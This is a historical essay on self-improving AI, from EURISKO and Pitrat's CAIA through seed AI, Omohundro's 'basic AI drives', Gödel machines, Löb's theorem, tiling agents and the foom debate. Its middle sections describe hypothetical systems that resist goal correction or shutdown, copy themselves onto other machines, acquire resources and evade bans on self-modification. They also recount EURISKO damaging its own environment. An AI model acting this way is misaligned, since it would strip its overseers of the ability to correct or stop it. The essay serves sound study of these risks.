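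EURISKO's results varied widely between subjects. In mathematics, it began with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand over about 500 hours. About 200 of these were interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and seven useful kinds of slot. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find there, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

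EURISKO did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips. It spent about ten times as long on this task as on Traveller. Roughly one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and one of the interesting ones was a compact device that performed two logical operations at once. James Gibbons, a Stanford expert on integrated circuits, had steered the project away from the physics of individual devices to a more abstract level of design.

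Lenat concluded that a program like EURISKO needed a subject that people had hardly explored and a computer could simulate. The subject should also have too many possibilities to search exhaustively, and a notation in which small changes usually made sense. He admitted that the argument was circular, because he had drawn these conditions from the same successes and failures he used them to explain.

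Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had seemed promising but that nothing had come of it, and no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. He credited Lenat, however, with trying to explain AM's problems, which he thought was unusual in AI. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for the field because nobody had followed up by studying why it succeeded and failed.

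In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program needs extensive specific knowledge to perform a difficult task well and broad general knowledge to cope with surprises. According to a history of EURISKO on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, Lenat began Cyc, a vast database of common sense, because new concepts and heuristics had to be entered for every subject. Improvements had accumulated within a subject, but a person still had to prepare each new subject. Writers on self-improving AI later disagreed about how much to conclude from this.

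### Pitrat's case for bootstrapping AI

Pitrat, a French AI pioneer who died in 2019, compared bootstrapping to the way people used crude hammers to make better ones. Monique Baron and Monique Grandbastien, two former members of his research group, report in their tribute *Introduction (FR)* (2022) that he expected to need AI's help to reach strong AI, by which he meant general systems that outperform people.

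Pitrat's reason was the difficulty of the task. His colleague Basile Starynkevitch (2020), in *From CAIA to RefPerSys*, summarises his view that intelligence has no simple theory, so any AI system must be complex and must keep changing. Pitrat also thought human developers were too intelligent for their programs' good, because they worked out the clever parts themselves and left the software with little intelligence of its own. He wanted to hand that work to the software gradually, through bootstrapping.

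Pitrat tried the idea in the early 1980s with a system called MACISTE, which developed into CAIA, his artificial AI scientist. *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (2008) describes five agents, three of which are the most important.

- MALICE solves constraint problems, in which several conditions must hold at once. In one familiar kind, letters replace the digits in a sum and the solver has to work out which digit each letter represents. MALICE looks for elegant solutions.
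- MONITOR watches MALICE as it works.
- MANAGER chooses its own tasks. It generates knowledge for MALICE, invents new problems and runs experiments. It also writes programs that solve particular problems by working through combinations, looks for anomalies in the results and tries to explain why MALICE missed an elegant solution.

CAIA ran for several weeks at a time without help. It worked more like a researcher than EURISKO did, because MANAGER set problems and investigated failures.

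### How CAIA wrote its own code

Pitrat wanted to tell the machine what was true and let it work out what to do. Knowledge stated this way is called declarative. Starynkevitch and Abhishek Chakravarti (2021), in *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat*, repeat an example he gave in 1982. A program can use the statement A = B + C to add B and C, to find B by subtracting C from A, to find C by subtracting B from A, or to detect a contradiction if the three values do not fit. An ordinary instruction to add B and C does only the first of these.

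CAIA held its knowledge as sets of conditional rules in no particular order. On a single command, it translated every set into C, compiled the result and linked it into a new version of itself. The rules for translating rules went through the same process. On Starynkevitch's computer, a complete rebuild took about half an hour and produced nearly 515,000 lines in 3,834 files. CAIA could also write and compile new C while running, then load it immediately.

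The rebuild added no new ideas, just as an ordinary compiler bootstrap adds none, so CAIA improved only when its rules changed. MANAGER could generate some knowledge, but much still depended on Pitrat, who had designed the system over decades and was its only regular user. CAIA's memory had a fixed size, and enlarging it required a complete rebuild. Pitrat kept the format of its data files in handwritten notebooks and never published it. The generated C had very short names and no comments, and Starynkevitch had to write a small program to repair one file before it would compile with a modern compiler.

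CAIA also relied on the GCC compiler and the Linux operating system, neither of which it had written. Pitrat told Starynkevitch that he didn't depend much on GCC, because CAIA used only a small part of the C language. Starynkevitch found that compiling CAIA used about 80 per cent of GCC's optimisation steps, and guessed that CAIA would run perhaps 30 per cent slower without optimisation.

Writing CAIA's code by hand would have taken about 137 person-years, according to David A. Wheeler's cost-estimating program. Pitrat worked on CAIA for the last 30 years of his life. The ratio of these figures, more than four to one, doesn't measure how much CAIA raised his productivity, because the estimate assumes that people wrote every line, and a machine may use far more lines than a person would. CAIA wrote all of its own C, but Pitrat's time still limited its progress.

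### RefPerSys

Starynkevitch received CAIA's code from Pitrat in 2016 and later began a possible successor, RefPerSys, short for Reflexive Persistent System. He describes its development as a staircase, in which each small feature helps build the next version.

RefPerSys reverses several of Pitrat's choices. It is free software with outside contributors, saves its data as readable text, and uses existing libraries. In 2020, however, most of its distinctive abilities were still only planned. Starynkevitch listed generating most of its own code as future work, and its task scheduler did not yet exist. The project was still in development in 2021.

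### What each program improved, and who judged it

| | EURISKO | CAIA |
|---|---|---|
| What improved | Heuristics, kinds of slot, game and chip designs, and occasionally its own Lisp code | Knowledge for solving problems, and the C code it generated from its rules |
| What judged the changes | Simulations and records of past use, with Lenat reviewing the results | MANAGER's experiments and checks for anomalies, with Pitrat overseeing the system |
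| What stopped the loop | Edits to long code rarely worked, and people had to prepare each new subject | Rebuilding added no ideas, and only Pitrat knew the system well enough to develop it |

Both programs could test a change quickly, entirely inside the computer. Neither Lenat's paper nor Pitrat's summary of CAIA measures whether one round of improvement made the next more productive. The second Traveller victory is the best evidence for such an effect, though Lenat's selection also contributed to that victory.

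Good and Minsky had combined their forecasts with warnings, but Lenat's *EURISKO* contains no call for caution. Lenat treated H59 as a strange bug. When the program damaged its own environment by tampering with pieces of data called atoms in Lisp, he joked that humankind had also discovered atoms and become able to destroy its environment. Pitrat wrote in his book *Artificial Beings* (2009), which Starynkevitch quotes, that "the black box is the opposite of consciousness, and we must always avoid it". He meant this as a principle for designing a system that could examine itself. The finished CAIA could inspect and regenerate its own code, but other people found that code very hard to read.

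## 1998–2017: seed AI, and the demand that goals and self-trust be understood first

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Eliezer Yudkowsky called EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI, his term for a first program designed to improve mainly by rewriting itself. He wanted to build a better one as quickly as possible, but by the end of 2002 he had decided he did not know enough to start. People who worked on such designs came to focus on how a program's goals could survive repeated rewriting and what grounds a program could have for trusting its own replacement.

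### A plan for getting there fast

Yudkowsky had circulated a half-finished design the year before. His announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) listed "The Art of Seed AIs" among several alternative titles. The seed AI would start less intelligent than a person, redesign itself to become more intelligent, and use the added intelligence to redesign itself again.

He set 2010 as the target date and would have preferred 2005. He meant these as deadlines, not predictions, because he feared that nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, would give people weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first. He also expected opposition and suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries in case a government banned AI research.

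Yudkowsky thought source code was the natural subject for an AI. People can't perceive code directly the way they see a picture, so he compared a programmer to a blind painter filling in a picture one pixel at a time. A program that perceived code directly could help with ordinary debugging, which companies would pay for, and each improvement would also bring the program closer to understanding itself.

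1. Flare, a new programming language, would make programs easy for other programs to read and change.
2. Aicore, a general framework for AI, would match EURISKO and later exceed it.
3. A self-optimising compiler would translate freely between Flare and machine code, so that the AI could understand and improve every part of its own program.
4. The seed AI would redesign its own architecture.

Yudkowsky didn't expect the third stage to start a runaway process, because he thought it would produce a superbly optimised design with a few new tricks, but no wholly new design with a new purpose. An ordinary compiler bootstrap stops for much the same reason. The seed AI would also need some creativity, and the plan does not specify how much. Yudkowsky similarly worried that a proposed worldwide pool, in which AIs would exchange useful rules, might produce all its interesting results in the first two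 days.

### What Flare was for

Yudkowsky and two Internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It launched the Flare project in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin (KurzweilAI, *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched*, 2001).

Programmers usually store code as plain text, so another program has to work out the code's structure before it can change anything safely. Flare would store code as a tree of labelled parts in XML, a general data format. A program could go straight to the part it needed and attach notes there without disturbing the rest. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) explains how this would help an AI take its first steps in self-modification.

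1. A programmer declares an invariant, which is a condition that must stay true. One example is that a function changes nothing outside itself.
2. The AI reads the function, together with any notes attached to it, and alters the code.
3. Flare runs the altered version and raises an error if it breaks the invariant.
4. A test suite attached to the function scores the result.

Here the test suite scores the AI's changes, and the invariants limit what the AI can do to raise its score. The invariants protect only the properties that someone thought to declare. A change that made a sorting function faster but broke it on very long lists could still pass if neither the invariants nor the tests covered such lists.

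Samantha Atkins, a participant on the mailing list where Yudkowsky discussed the project, objected that XML was meant for exchanging data and would cripple a language for demanding work. Yudkowsky quoted her in his reply, *Re: PROJ: Flare* (2001), and answered that the only alternatives for programmers were plain text and the much older language Lisp.

The institute estimated that between 90 and 97 per cent of self-improving AI was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages, and it did not claim that Flare would solve the main problem. Yudkowsky wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) that Flare would not determine the seed AI's design. The first milestone was to get the AI's parts working separately, and the next was to make them produce one thought together, with the programmers arranging every step in advance. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted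 encyclopedia entry, the Flare language project lapsed as the institute concentrated on the AI's goals.

### Why later corrections might fail

Yudkowsky set out the new priority in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He used "Friendly AI" to mean a system that benefits people without harming them, and continues to do so as it becomes far more capable.

Yudkowsky began with what a cautious designer should assume. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's income might assume half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer should assume ten times as much. Likewise, a cautious forecaster might expect an AI to need years of human help to surpass people, but its designer should plan for it to happen in hours or weeks with no help. On that assumption, the first version must contain no error from which people cannot recover. Yudkowsky regarded the assumption as more than a safety margin because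 he also thought a very rapid rise was the most likely outcome.

His main argument concerns rules that programmers impose on a system able to rewrite all of its own code. Suppose they add code that makes it believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras record. An immature system would keep the belief, but a more capable one, able to examine why it held each belief, would find the anomaly and remove it. If the programmers instead deleted a fast sorting algorithm, the system would sooner or later reinvent it, because fast sorting helps with almost any goal.

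"You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI," Yudkowsky wrote. He concluded that a feature lasts through many rewrites only if the system's own goals give it a reason to keep that feature. A prohibition without such support would not last.

By the same argument, a mistake in the goals could become permanent. Suppose developers build a system to produce fast compilers and forget to require correct ones. When they notice and propose a change to its goals, the system evaluates the change by the goals it already has. Correct compilers are slower, so the change scores badly. A weak system cannot stop its developers from making the change anyway, but a sufficiently capable one might, so the developers have to make the system accept correction before it is able to refuse.

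Goals might also change by accident. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who asks an AI for the time between 6:22 and 6:53 every evening for eight weeks. The AI learns a shortcut and always gives the hour as six. When the programmer asks at 7:13 one evening, it answers 6:13. A system with sound goals would count this as a mistake and fix it. Yudkowsky did not rely on this for shortcuts in the process that modifies goals, since an error there could alter the standard by which the system recognises errors. He wanted the system to check every such change deliberately.

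Yudkowsky therefore thought that listing good and bad actions was the least important part of the work. He thought programmers first had to build a system with the goal of learning what they meant. It would treat its current goals as an imperfect account of something outside itself, so it would take a correction as information rather than interference. This partly answered Minsky's warning that people's goals are ambiguous, because nobody would have to write out a complete set of wishes in advance. People would still have to decide whose judgments the system should learn from, and there was no working system to try the design on.

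The argument is strongest for a system that examines all of its code and keeps only what its goals justify. A system that improves kernels or training data may never examine the rules that restrict it. The need to get everything right the first time also depends on how quickly the system improves. If months pass between rounds of improvement, people can inspect each version and restore an earlier one, as long as they notice that something is wrong.

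### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky still opposed slowing down in 2001. He argued that more computing power would make it easier to build AI but not to give it good goals, so delay would help careless projects more than careful ones. He expected the work on goals to take at most a tenth of the programming time needed for everything else, too little to make a careful project lose the race.

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). In late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 proposals and worked out what they would have done. He decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". He had previously given careful reasons for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now thought that good reasons for taking a risk do not reduce it, and that being the best of the available projects would not protect him either.

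Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, called this strategy risky in a comment on the essay. He thought anyone who tried to solve the problem of goals without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that someone else would build a powerful AI in the meantime. Another reader replied that arriving sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

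Legg's first point has held up well. The early designs were for programs whose parts people could read and label, but companies went on to train neural networks, which learn behaviour that nobody explicitly programs. His second point, about competition, does not show that going ahead without the theory would be safe.

### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who was trying to build self-improving software, reached similar concerns through economics. He presented his four-step argument in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) and developed it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

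1. An AI with goals chooses actions that make those goals more likely. Improving itself makes all of its later actions more effective, so this will usually be a good choice.
2. Inconsistent choices waste resources. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each exchange and end up with what it had at the start. A self-improving system has reason to remove such faults, and would come to act as if it maximised expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.
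3. Such a system uses its present goals to judge any change to those goals, and will usually reject the change.
4. A system that has stopped running can achieve nothing further, and extra money, energy or computing power helps with almost any goal. The system therefore tends to protect itself and acquire resources.

Some invented figures illustrate the third step. A system values correct programs and expects to write 1,000 of them. Its developers offer to make it value short programs instead. It would then write 5,000 short programs, 200 of them correct. That outcome would score very highly under the new goal, but the system has to decide using its old goal, by which 200 correct programs are worse than 1,000.

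Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that appears unless the designer chooses goals that counteract it. In the 2008 paper, he warned that even a chess-playing robot might resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines. He also did not expect a ban on self-modification to work reliably, because a capable system could build a separate machine with the improved design or hire someone to carry out the actions it wanted.

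In 2001, Yudkowsky had already discussed "convergent subgoals", which are useful for many final goals. He pointed out that a subgoal has no special power over a particular system just because it is convergent. He thought designers could work with some of these subgoals, including self-improvement, but he wanted designers to avoid any drive to preserve the system's current goals, because it would obstruct correction.

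The main objection to Omohundro is that the second step does not establish that a system has the kind of goals the last two steps need. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained why in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any behaviour maximises some utility function, since one can always assign the highest value to whatever the system does. A robot that only twitches is perfectly consistent if it values twitching, so consistency alone does not give a system goals about the future of the world.

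A compiler can search very effectively for optimisations without protecting itself, because its search compares programs and does not take into account whether someone might switch off the computer. Omohundro's conclusion does follow for a system that plans actions in the outside world, models itself as part of that world and has goals it can advance by staying in operation. His argument does not show whether a given method of building AI will produce such a system, and finding out requires studying the systems themselves.

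### Safe systems as scaffolding

Omohundro did not trust people to check complicated software. In his Stanford talk, he recalled about 30 lines of parallel code that fifteen researchers and graduate students had examined over six months before anyone found a serious timing error. He concluded that "software should not be written by people". He wanted machines to write it and prove it correct.

His *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) applies this to self-improving AI in what he called the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy. Developers would begin with a system mathematically proven to run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down under specified conditions. They would use it to help design a more capable system with fewer restrictions and a new proof of safety, then repeat the process, requiring high confidence at every stage.

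The approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. If a small, reliable program can check each step of the restricted system's argument, people need not trust the system's ingenuity, though they still have to trust the statement it proves. A proof that a program uses only one computer depends on an accurate description of that computer, and does not show whether the program's advice is good. Later stages would have to move from proving that a program "stays within its memory" to proving that it "does not harm people". That would require a precise definition of harm, which the earlier stages do not need and nobody has supplied.

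### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist working in Switzerland, had already designed a system that would use proofs to rewrite itself. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program with two parts. One acts in the world and collects rewards, while the other searches for proofs about the whole program, including the search itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's initial code and the rewards.

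The machine switches to a new program p only after it has proved that

E[R | switch to p now] > E[R | keep searching],

where R is total future reward and E is its expected value. This condition takes account of the cost of switching. Suppose the machine earns one point for every problem it solves, and each takes 100 seconds. A rewrite would reduce this to 80 seconds but take 1,000 seconds to install. With 10,000 seconds left, the machine could solve 100 problems without the rewrite or 112 with it. With only 4,000 seconds left, it could solve 40 without it or 37 with it, so it should leave its code alone.

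The right-hand side of the condition includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting, so Schmidhuber could prove that each switch is the best available choice, given the axioms and the definition of reward. The machine can replace any part of itself, even the proof searcher, and its current utility function governs every replacement.

That guarantee depends on the axioms. If they describe the hardware wrongly, a valid proof can recommend a harmful change. If the reward measures only speed, the machine will pursue speed regardless of correctness. Schmidhuber also recognised that some real improvements cannot be proved, so the machine has to ignore them.

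The search is also extremely slow. It divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives each one half as much as a program one bit shorter. A program 40 bits longer than another therefore receives about a trillionth as much time. The machine may never prove that any useful change is worth making. The much later Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of requiring proof that they are worth making.

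### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb, a German-born logician, published the theorem that causes most trouble for self-approving programs in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal theory with clearly specified axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a theory T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ. This is surprising, because people who use a theory normally assume that all its theorems are true. If φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, Löb's theorem implies that T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

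The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability. A standard construction gives a ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Assume that T ⊢ (□φ → φ).

1. If T proves ψ, it can also prove □ψ by checking that proof. Together, ψ and □ψ give φ. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
2. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
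4. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and φ follows from line 2.

An agent, A, takes an action b only after proving in T that b achieves its goal, G. It is considering building a successor, B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. A cannot foresee exactly what B will do, so it would like to argue generally that B will act only if T proves that the action achieves G, that whatever T proves is true, and that whatever B does will therefore achieve G.

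The middle step requires T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only for actions where it already proves b → G. A would therefore have to check each action itself before building B, and would gain nothing from B's greater speed. A cannot accept B just because B relies on T, even though A relies on T for its own actions.

A may still be able to approve B in another way, for example by studying B's code and proving directly that B never writes outside its own memory. The theorem blocks only the general argument from a shared theory, but A needs that argument if B is going to find plans that A could not.

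### A chain that runs out

A stronger theory can include axioms stating that whatever a weaker one proves is true. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms of this kind about T₀. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

| Agent | Theory | Successor it can approve by this argument |
|---|---|---|
| A₃ | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| A₂ | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| A₁ | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
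| A₀ | T₀ | None |

A₃ can prove that its successor will act only when T₂ proves that the action achieves G. The extra axioms of T₃ state that everything T₂ proves is true, so A₃ can approve the successor without predicting its actions. The same reasoning works for A₂ and A₁. A₀ has no such axioms, so the chain ends after three successors.

The developers could start with T₁₀₀ and get a hundred successors. At one rewrite a day, the chain would last a little over three months. Each agent may be much faster than the one before, but it can prove less. For example, T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent, which T₂ itself cannot prove. A system meant to improve without limit would have to adopt a weaker theory at every step.

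The developers can't avoid the problem by giving T an axiom that all of its theorems are true. Löb's theorem would then apply to every φ, so T would prove every statement, including that harmful actions are safe.

### Tiling agents and the limits of prediction

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky described its strategy as finding people who could map the theoretical problems blocking Friendly AI, and enough money to support them. He and Marcello Herreshoff had already described the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor that uses the same standards, that successor can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

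One of the partial solutions in the paper uses a number, κ, whose value the theory does not specify. If a successor proves a claim about κ, the agent may conclude only that the claim holds for κ − 1. Accepting this slightly weaker conclusion lets the agent avoid Löb's theorem. All the agents can use the same written axioms, so the chain of successors need not end after a fixed number of steps. The method suits agents that reason with certainty in a simple formal world, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not find a satisfactory version for agents that have to rely on probabilities.

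In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), MIRI researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares asked what any good solution to the problem of trusting a more intelligent successor would have to do. They named the problem after Vernor Vinge, who had observed that an author cannot write a convincing character much more intelligent than himself. An agent that could predict every action of a more intelligent successor would already be as intelligent, so it has to trust the successor for general reasons, as someone can expect a chess champion to win without knowing any of the moves.

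Under the usual theory of rational choice, an agent calculates the expected utility of building a successor by considering everything the successor might do and how likely each action is. If the successor will make ten decisions with 100 options each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. The theory assumes that the agent can work through them all, so Fallenstein and Soares instead studied agents that prove general statements about their successors.

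Fallenstein and Soares also discussed the procrastination paradox, a case in which too much trust is harmful. A series of agents must press a button at least once, and it doesn't matter when. The first agent reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. Each successor reasons the same way, and no agent ever presses the button. An acceptable theory has to let agents trust their successors without letting them put off the task forever. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed several formal systems that meet part of this requirement, but none that also handles uncertainty realistically.

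### Probabilities for mathematical claims

An agent that cannot prove a claim might still judge it 95 per cent likely. Ordinary probability theory gives little help here, because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016).

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A contract on a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the probability that the reasoner assigns to the sentence. Suppose the reasoner prices contracts on a sentence and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader can sell the reasoner both for $1.20 and will have to pay out only $1, because only one of the two can be true, making a profit of 20 cents. A logical inductor is a reasoner against which no efficiently computable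 trading strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that many useful properties follow. The inductor's probabilities settle down over time, and it learns patterns in mathematical facts before it can prove them individually. It also learns to trust its later judgments. Roughly, for a later day m,

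Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) ≥ p) ≳ p.

If the inductor on day n supposes that it will assign φ a probability of at least p on day m, it already assigns φ a probability of about p or more. The error disappears as n grows. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the inductor never has to prove that all its later beliefs are true.

The result comes closer to the way a person trusts future research, but does not give an agent a safe method for rewriting itself. The inductor trusts later beliefs produced by the same algorithm, but a successor may use a different one. The algorithm is far too slow for practical problems, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The result also covers only what to believe. An agent must still decide what to do, and needs goals it can preserve or correct.

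### Whether real systems need any of this

Many people doubted that such work would ever matter to engineers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay complained that his position had never been tested and that he had produced nothing anyone could evaluate. Modern AI strengthens this complaint, because a neural network has no list of axioms and doesn't need a proof before it acts. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent its developers from training a successor, testing it and deciding whether the results are good enough.

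Fallenstein and Soares agreed that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They defended the work as the best formal model then available of how an agent might reason about a more intelligent successor, and hoped its insights would carry over to realistic systems. That is a reason to study the model, but not a reason to expect a practical self-improvement loop to fail where the model does. The strongest evidence for their approach would be a method, derived from the theory, that helped people judge a trained system, but none of the three papers contains one.

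The objection shows that developers can proceed without proofs, but not how much confidence their tests justify. Suppose a successor fails, unpredictably, in 0.3 per cent of cases. It would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests, yet it would fail about 3,000 times in a million later uses. This estimate assumes that the later uses resemble the tests, but a successor that can do more than its predecessor will probably meet situations that nobody tested.

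## 2008–2026: the dispute over whether better tools keep producing better tools

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Schmidhuber all planned for programs that would find many ways to improve themselves. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that a small project could gain so much from improving its own tools. He and Yudkowsky argued the point in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who had spent years trying to improve the way people make improvements.

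### Engelbart and the firm called UberTool

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) proposed that a team use computers to build better tools for its own work, then use those tools to build the next set. Nielsen (2015), in slides for a discussion of the paper, quotes Engelbart's aim of "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". Engelbart wanted people, rather than machines alone, to achieve this by combining electronic aids with better concepts, notation and methods, while still using hunches and trial and error.

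His team built much of what he had imagined. In 1968, he demonstrated a working system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. It had a mouse, interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that the web later relied on.

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company, UberTool, with a more ambitious version of the plan. He said that one tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a cycle. For example, a compiler helps engineers write chip-design software, the software helps them design a faster chip, and the chip runs the compiler. If the cycle is short and each tool strongly aids the next, all of them can improve together very quickly. UberTool would keep its main improvements secret and go on improving its tools until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked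 what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Engelbart had come closer to carrying out the UberTool plan than anyone else Hanson knew of, and had understood what computer tools would look like long before most people did. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the team's tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

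Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see a modern computer. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from the many people who build and use the tools. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI systems to take over the world by improving itself if UberTool could not.

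Engelbart's project is only one case, and Hanson gave no measurement of the team's productivity. His argument depends on the more general premise that useful improvements are numerous, small and scattered among many people. One of his readers objected that the computing industry as a whole had become the UberTool, since engineers could hardly design a modern processor without existing ones. Computing tools did help people make better ones, but the benefits spread across thousands of firms, which is compatible with Hanson's premise.

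How fast tools improve is a separate question from who benefits. Hanson listed conditions that would help one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information and shared standards would hold the leader back, because rivals could copy its best ideas. Yudkowsky accepted the list and proposed adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and did not see why AI systems would gain more from past successes than human teams did.

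### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky replied to the Engelbart example by distinguishing a better tool from a better mind. He supposed, generously, that a computer made a researcher 10 per cent better at the kind of work that leads to better computers. The researcher still had to do the rest of that work, and a mouse could not design its own successor. If each click of the mouse had instead raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, Engelbart would have become better at everything he did next, including looking for further improvements.

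He worked through a simpler case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He had already guessed there that much better computers would barely help Intel's engineers. He then supposed that the engineers and the rest of the economy were software running on the chips the engineers designed, and that chip speed doubled after every 18 months of work, as the engineers experienced time.

1. The first doubling takes 18 months by the calendar.
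2. The engineers now think and work twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take nine months by the calendar.
3. The third doubling takes four and a half months, and the intervals go on halving.

All the doublings together would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky pointed out that known physics rules out infinite computation in a finite time, so something must eventually stop the process. He also allowed for delays. If chip design stalled for ten years of the engineers' time, the calendar delay would be ten years divided by their speed at that point.

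He did not consider the case realistic. He assumed that robots would give the engineers hands and senses as fast as their minds, so that building and testing would keep up with thinking. If they did not, he wrote, progress would depend on how quickly the engineers could improve their sensors and manipulators. The case also leaves out the possibility he considered most important, that minds could become more intelligent as well as faster. He thought a chimpanzee could not do in 100 years what a person does in 95.

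Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" in two ways. If it meant accelerating growth, nobody had shown that self-improving AI would be recursive. If it meant only that several factors in a loop reinforce one another, the growth need not accelerate. He added that the model left out standard components of even the simplest economic growth models. Yudkowsky conceded that most AI systems would not take off, and that the loop would slow progress down if each advance brought less than proportional returns.

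Yudkowsky's case therefore requires that AI can improve the mind that does the research, and that this mind's ability to find new improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Neither he nor Hanson had an estimate of how these two rates compare.

### The compiler as a contrast and as a model

Yudkowsky had used the compiler as a contrast to AI. A compiler that compiles itself soon stops improving because the faster copy produces no new ideas, and he thought a sufficiently capable AI would produce them. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang drew the opposite conclusion from the same example in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter*. A reader's summary of the essay describes a series of three compilers, after which there is no further gain. Chiang regarded this as a good guide to what would happen if an AI program tried to improve itself.

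As Kristian Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang found an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely he examined its assumptions. One assumption is that intelligence can be used to produce more intelligence, so that, for example, a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's from 300 to 350. Chiang saw no reason to think that intelligence works this way. He also compared running a program as capable as an average programmer at a hundred times normal speed for a year to locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task.

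This last point is close to Yudkowsky's remark about the chimpanzee, since both men thought speed was no substitute for ability. But they disagreed about whether a program could increase its own ability. Chiang assumes that an AI program working on itself is like a compiler, in that each version can find only what the previous one could. That is a fair description of CAIA, whose rebuilds added nothing unless its rules changed. The assumption is less convincing for a system that learns, because training can change which ideas the next version produces. How large that change will be cannot be determined from the comparison with a compiler.

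*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blogger's reply to Chiang, objects to the size of the step from 300 to 350. It argues that a step from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and that a program could repeat it 50 times. This works only if later steps do not shrink too fast. If each step were nine-tenths the size of the last, the program would level off near 310. The blogger also argues that developers can already make a system more intelligent without understanding it, by giving it more computing power. This is true, but somebody has to supply the chips, so the loop can sustain itself only if better software achieves more with existing chips or earns the money to buy more.

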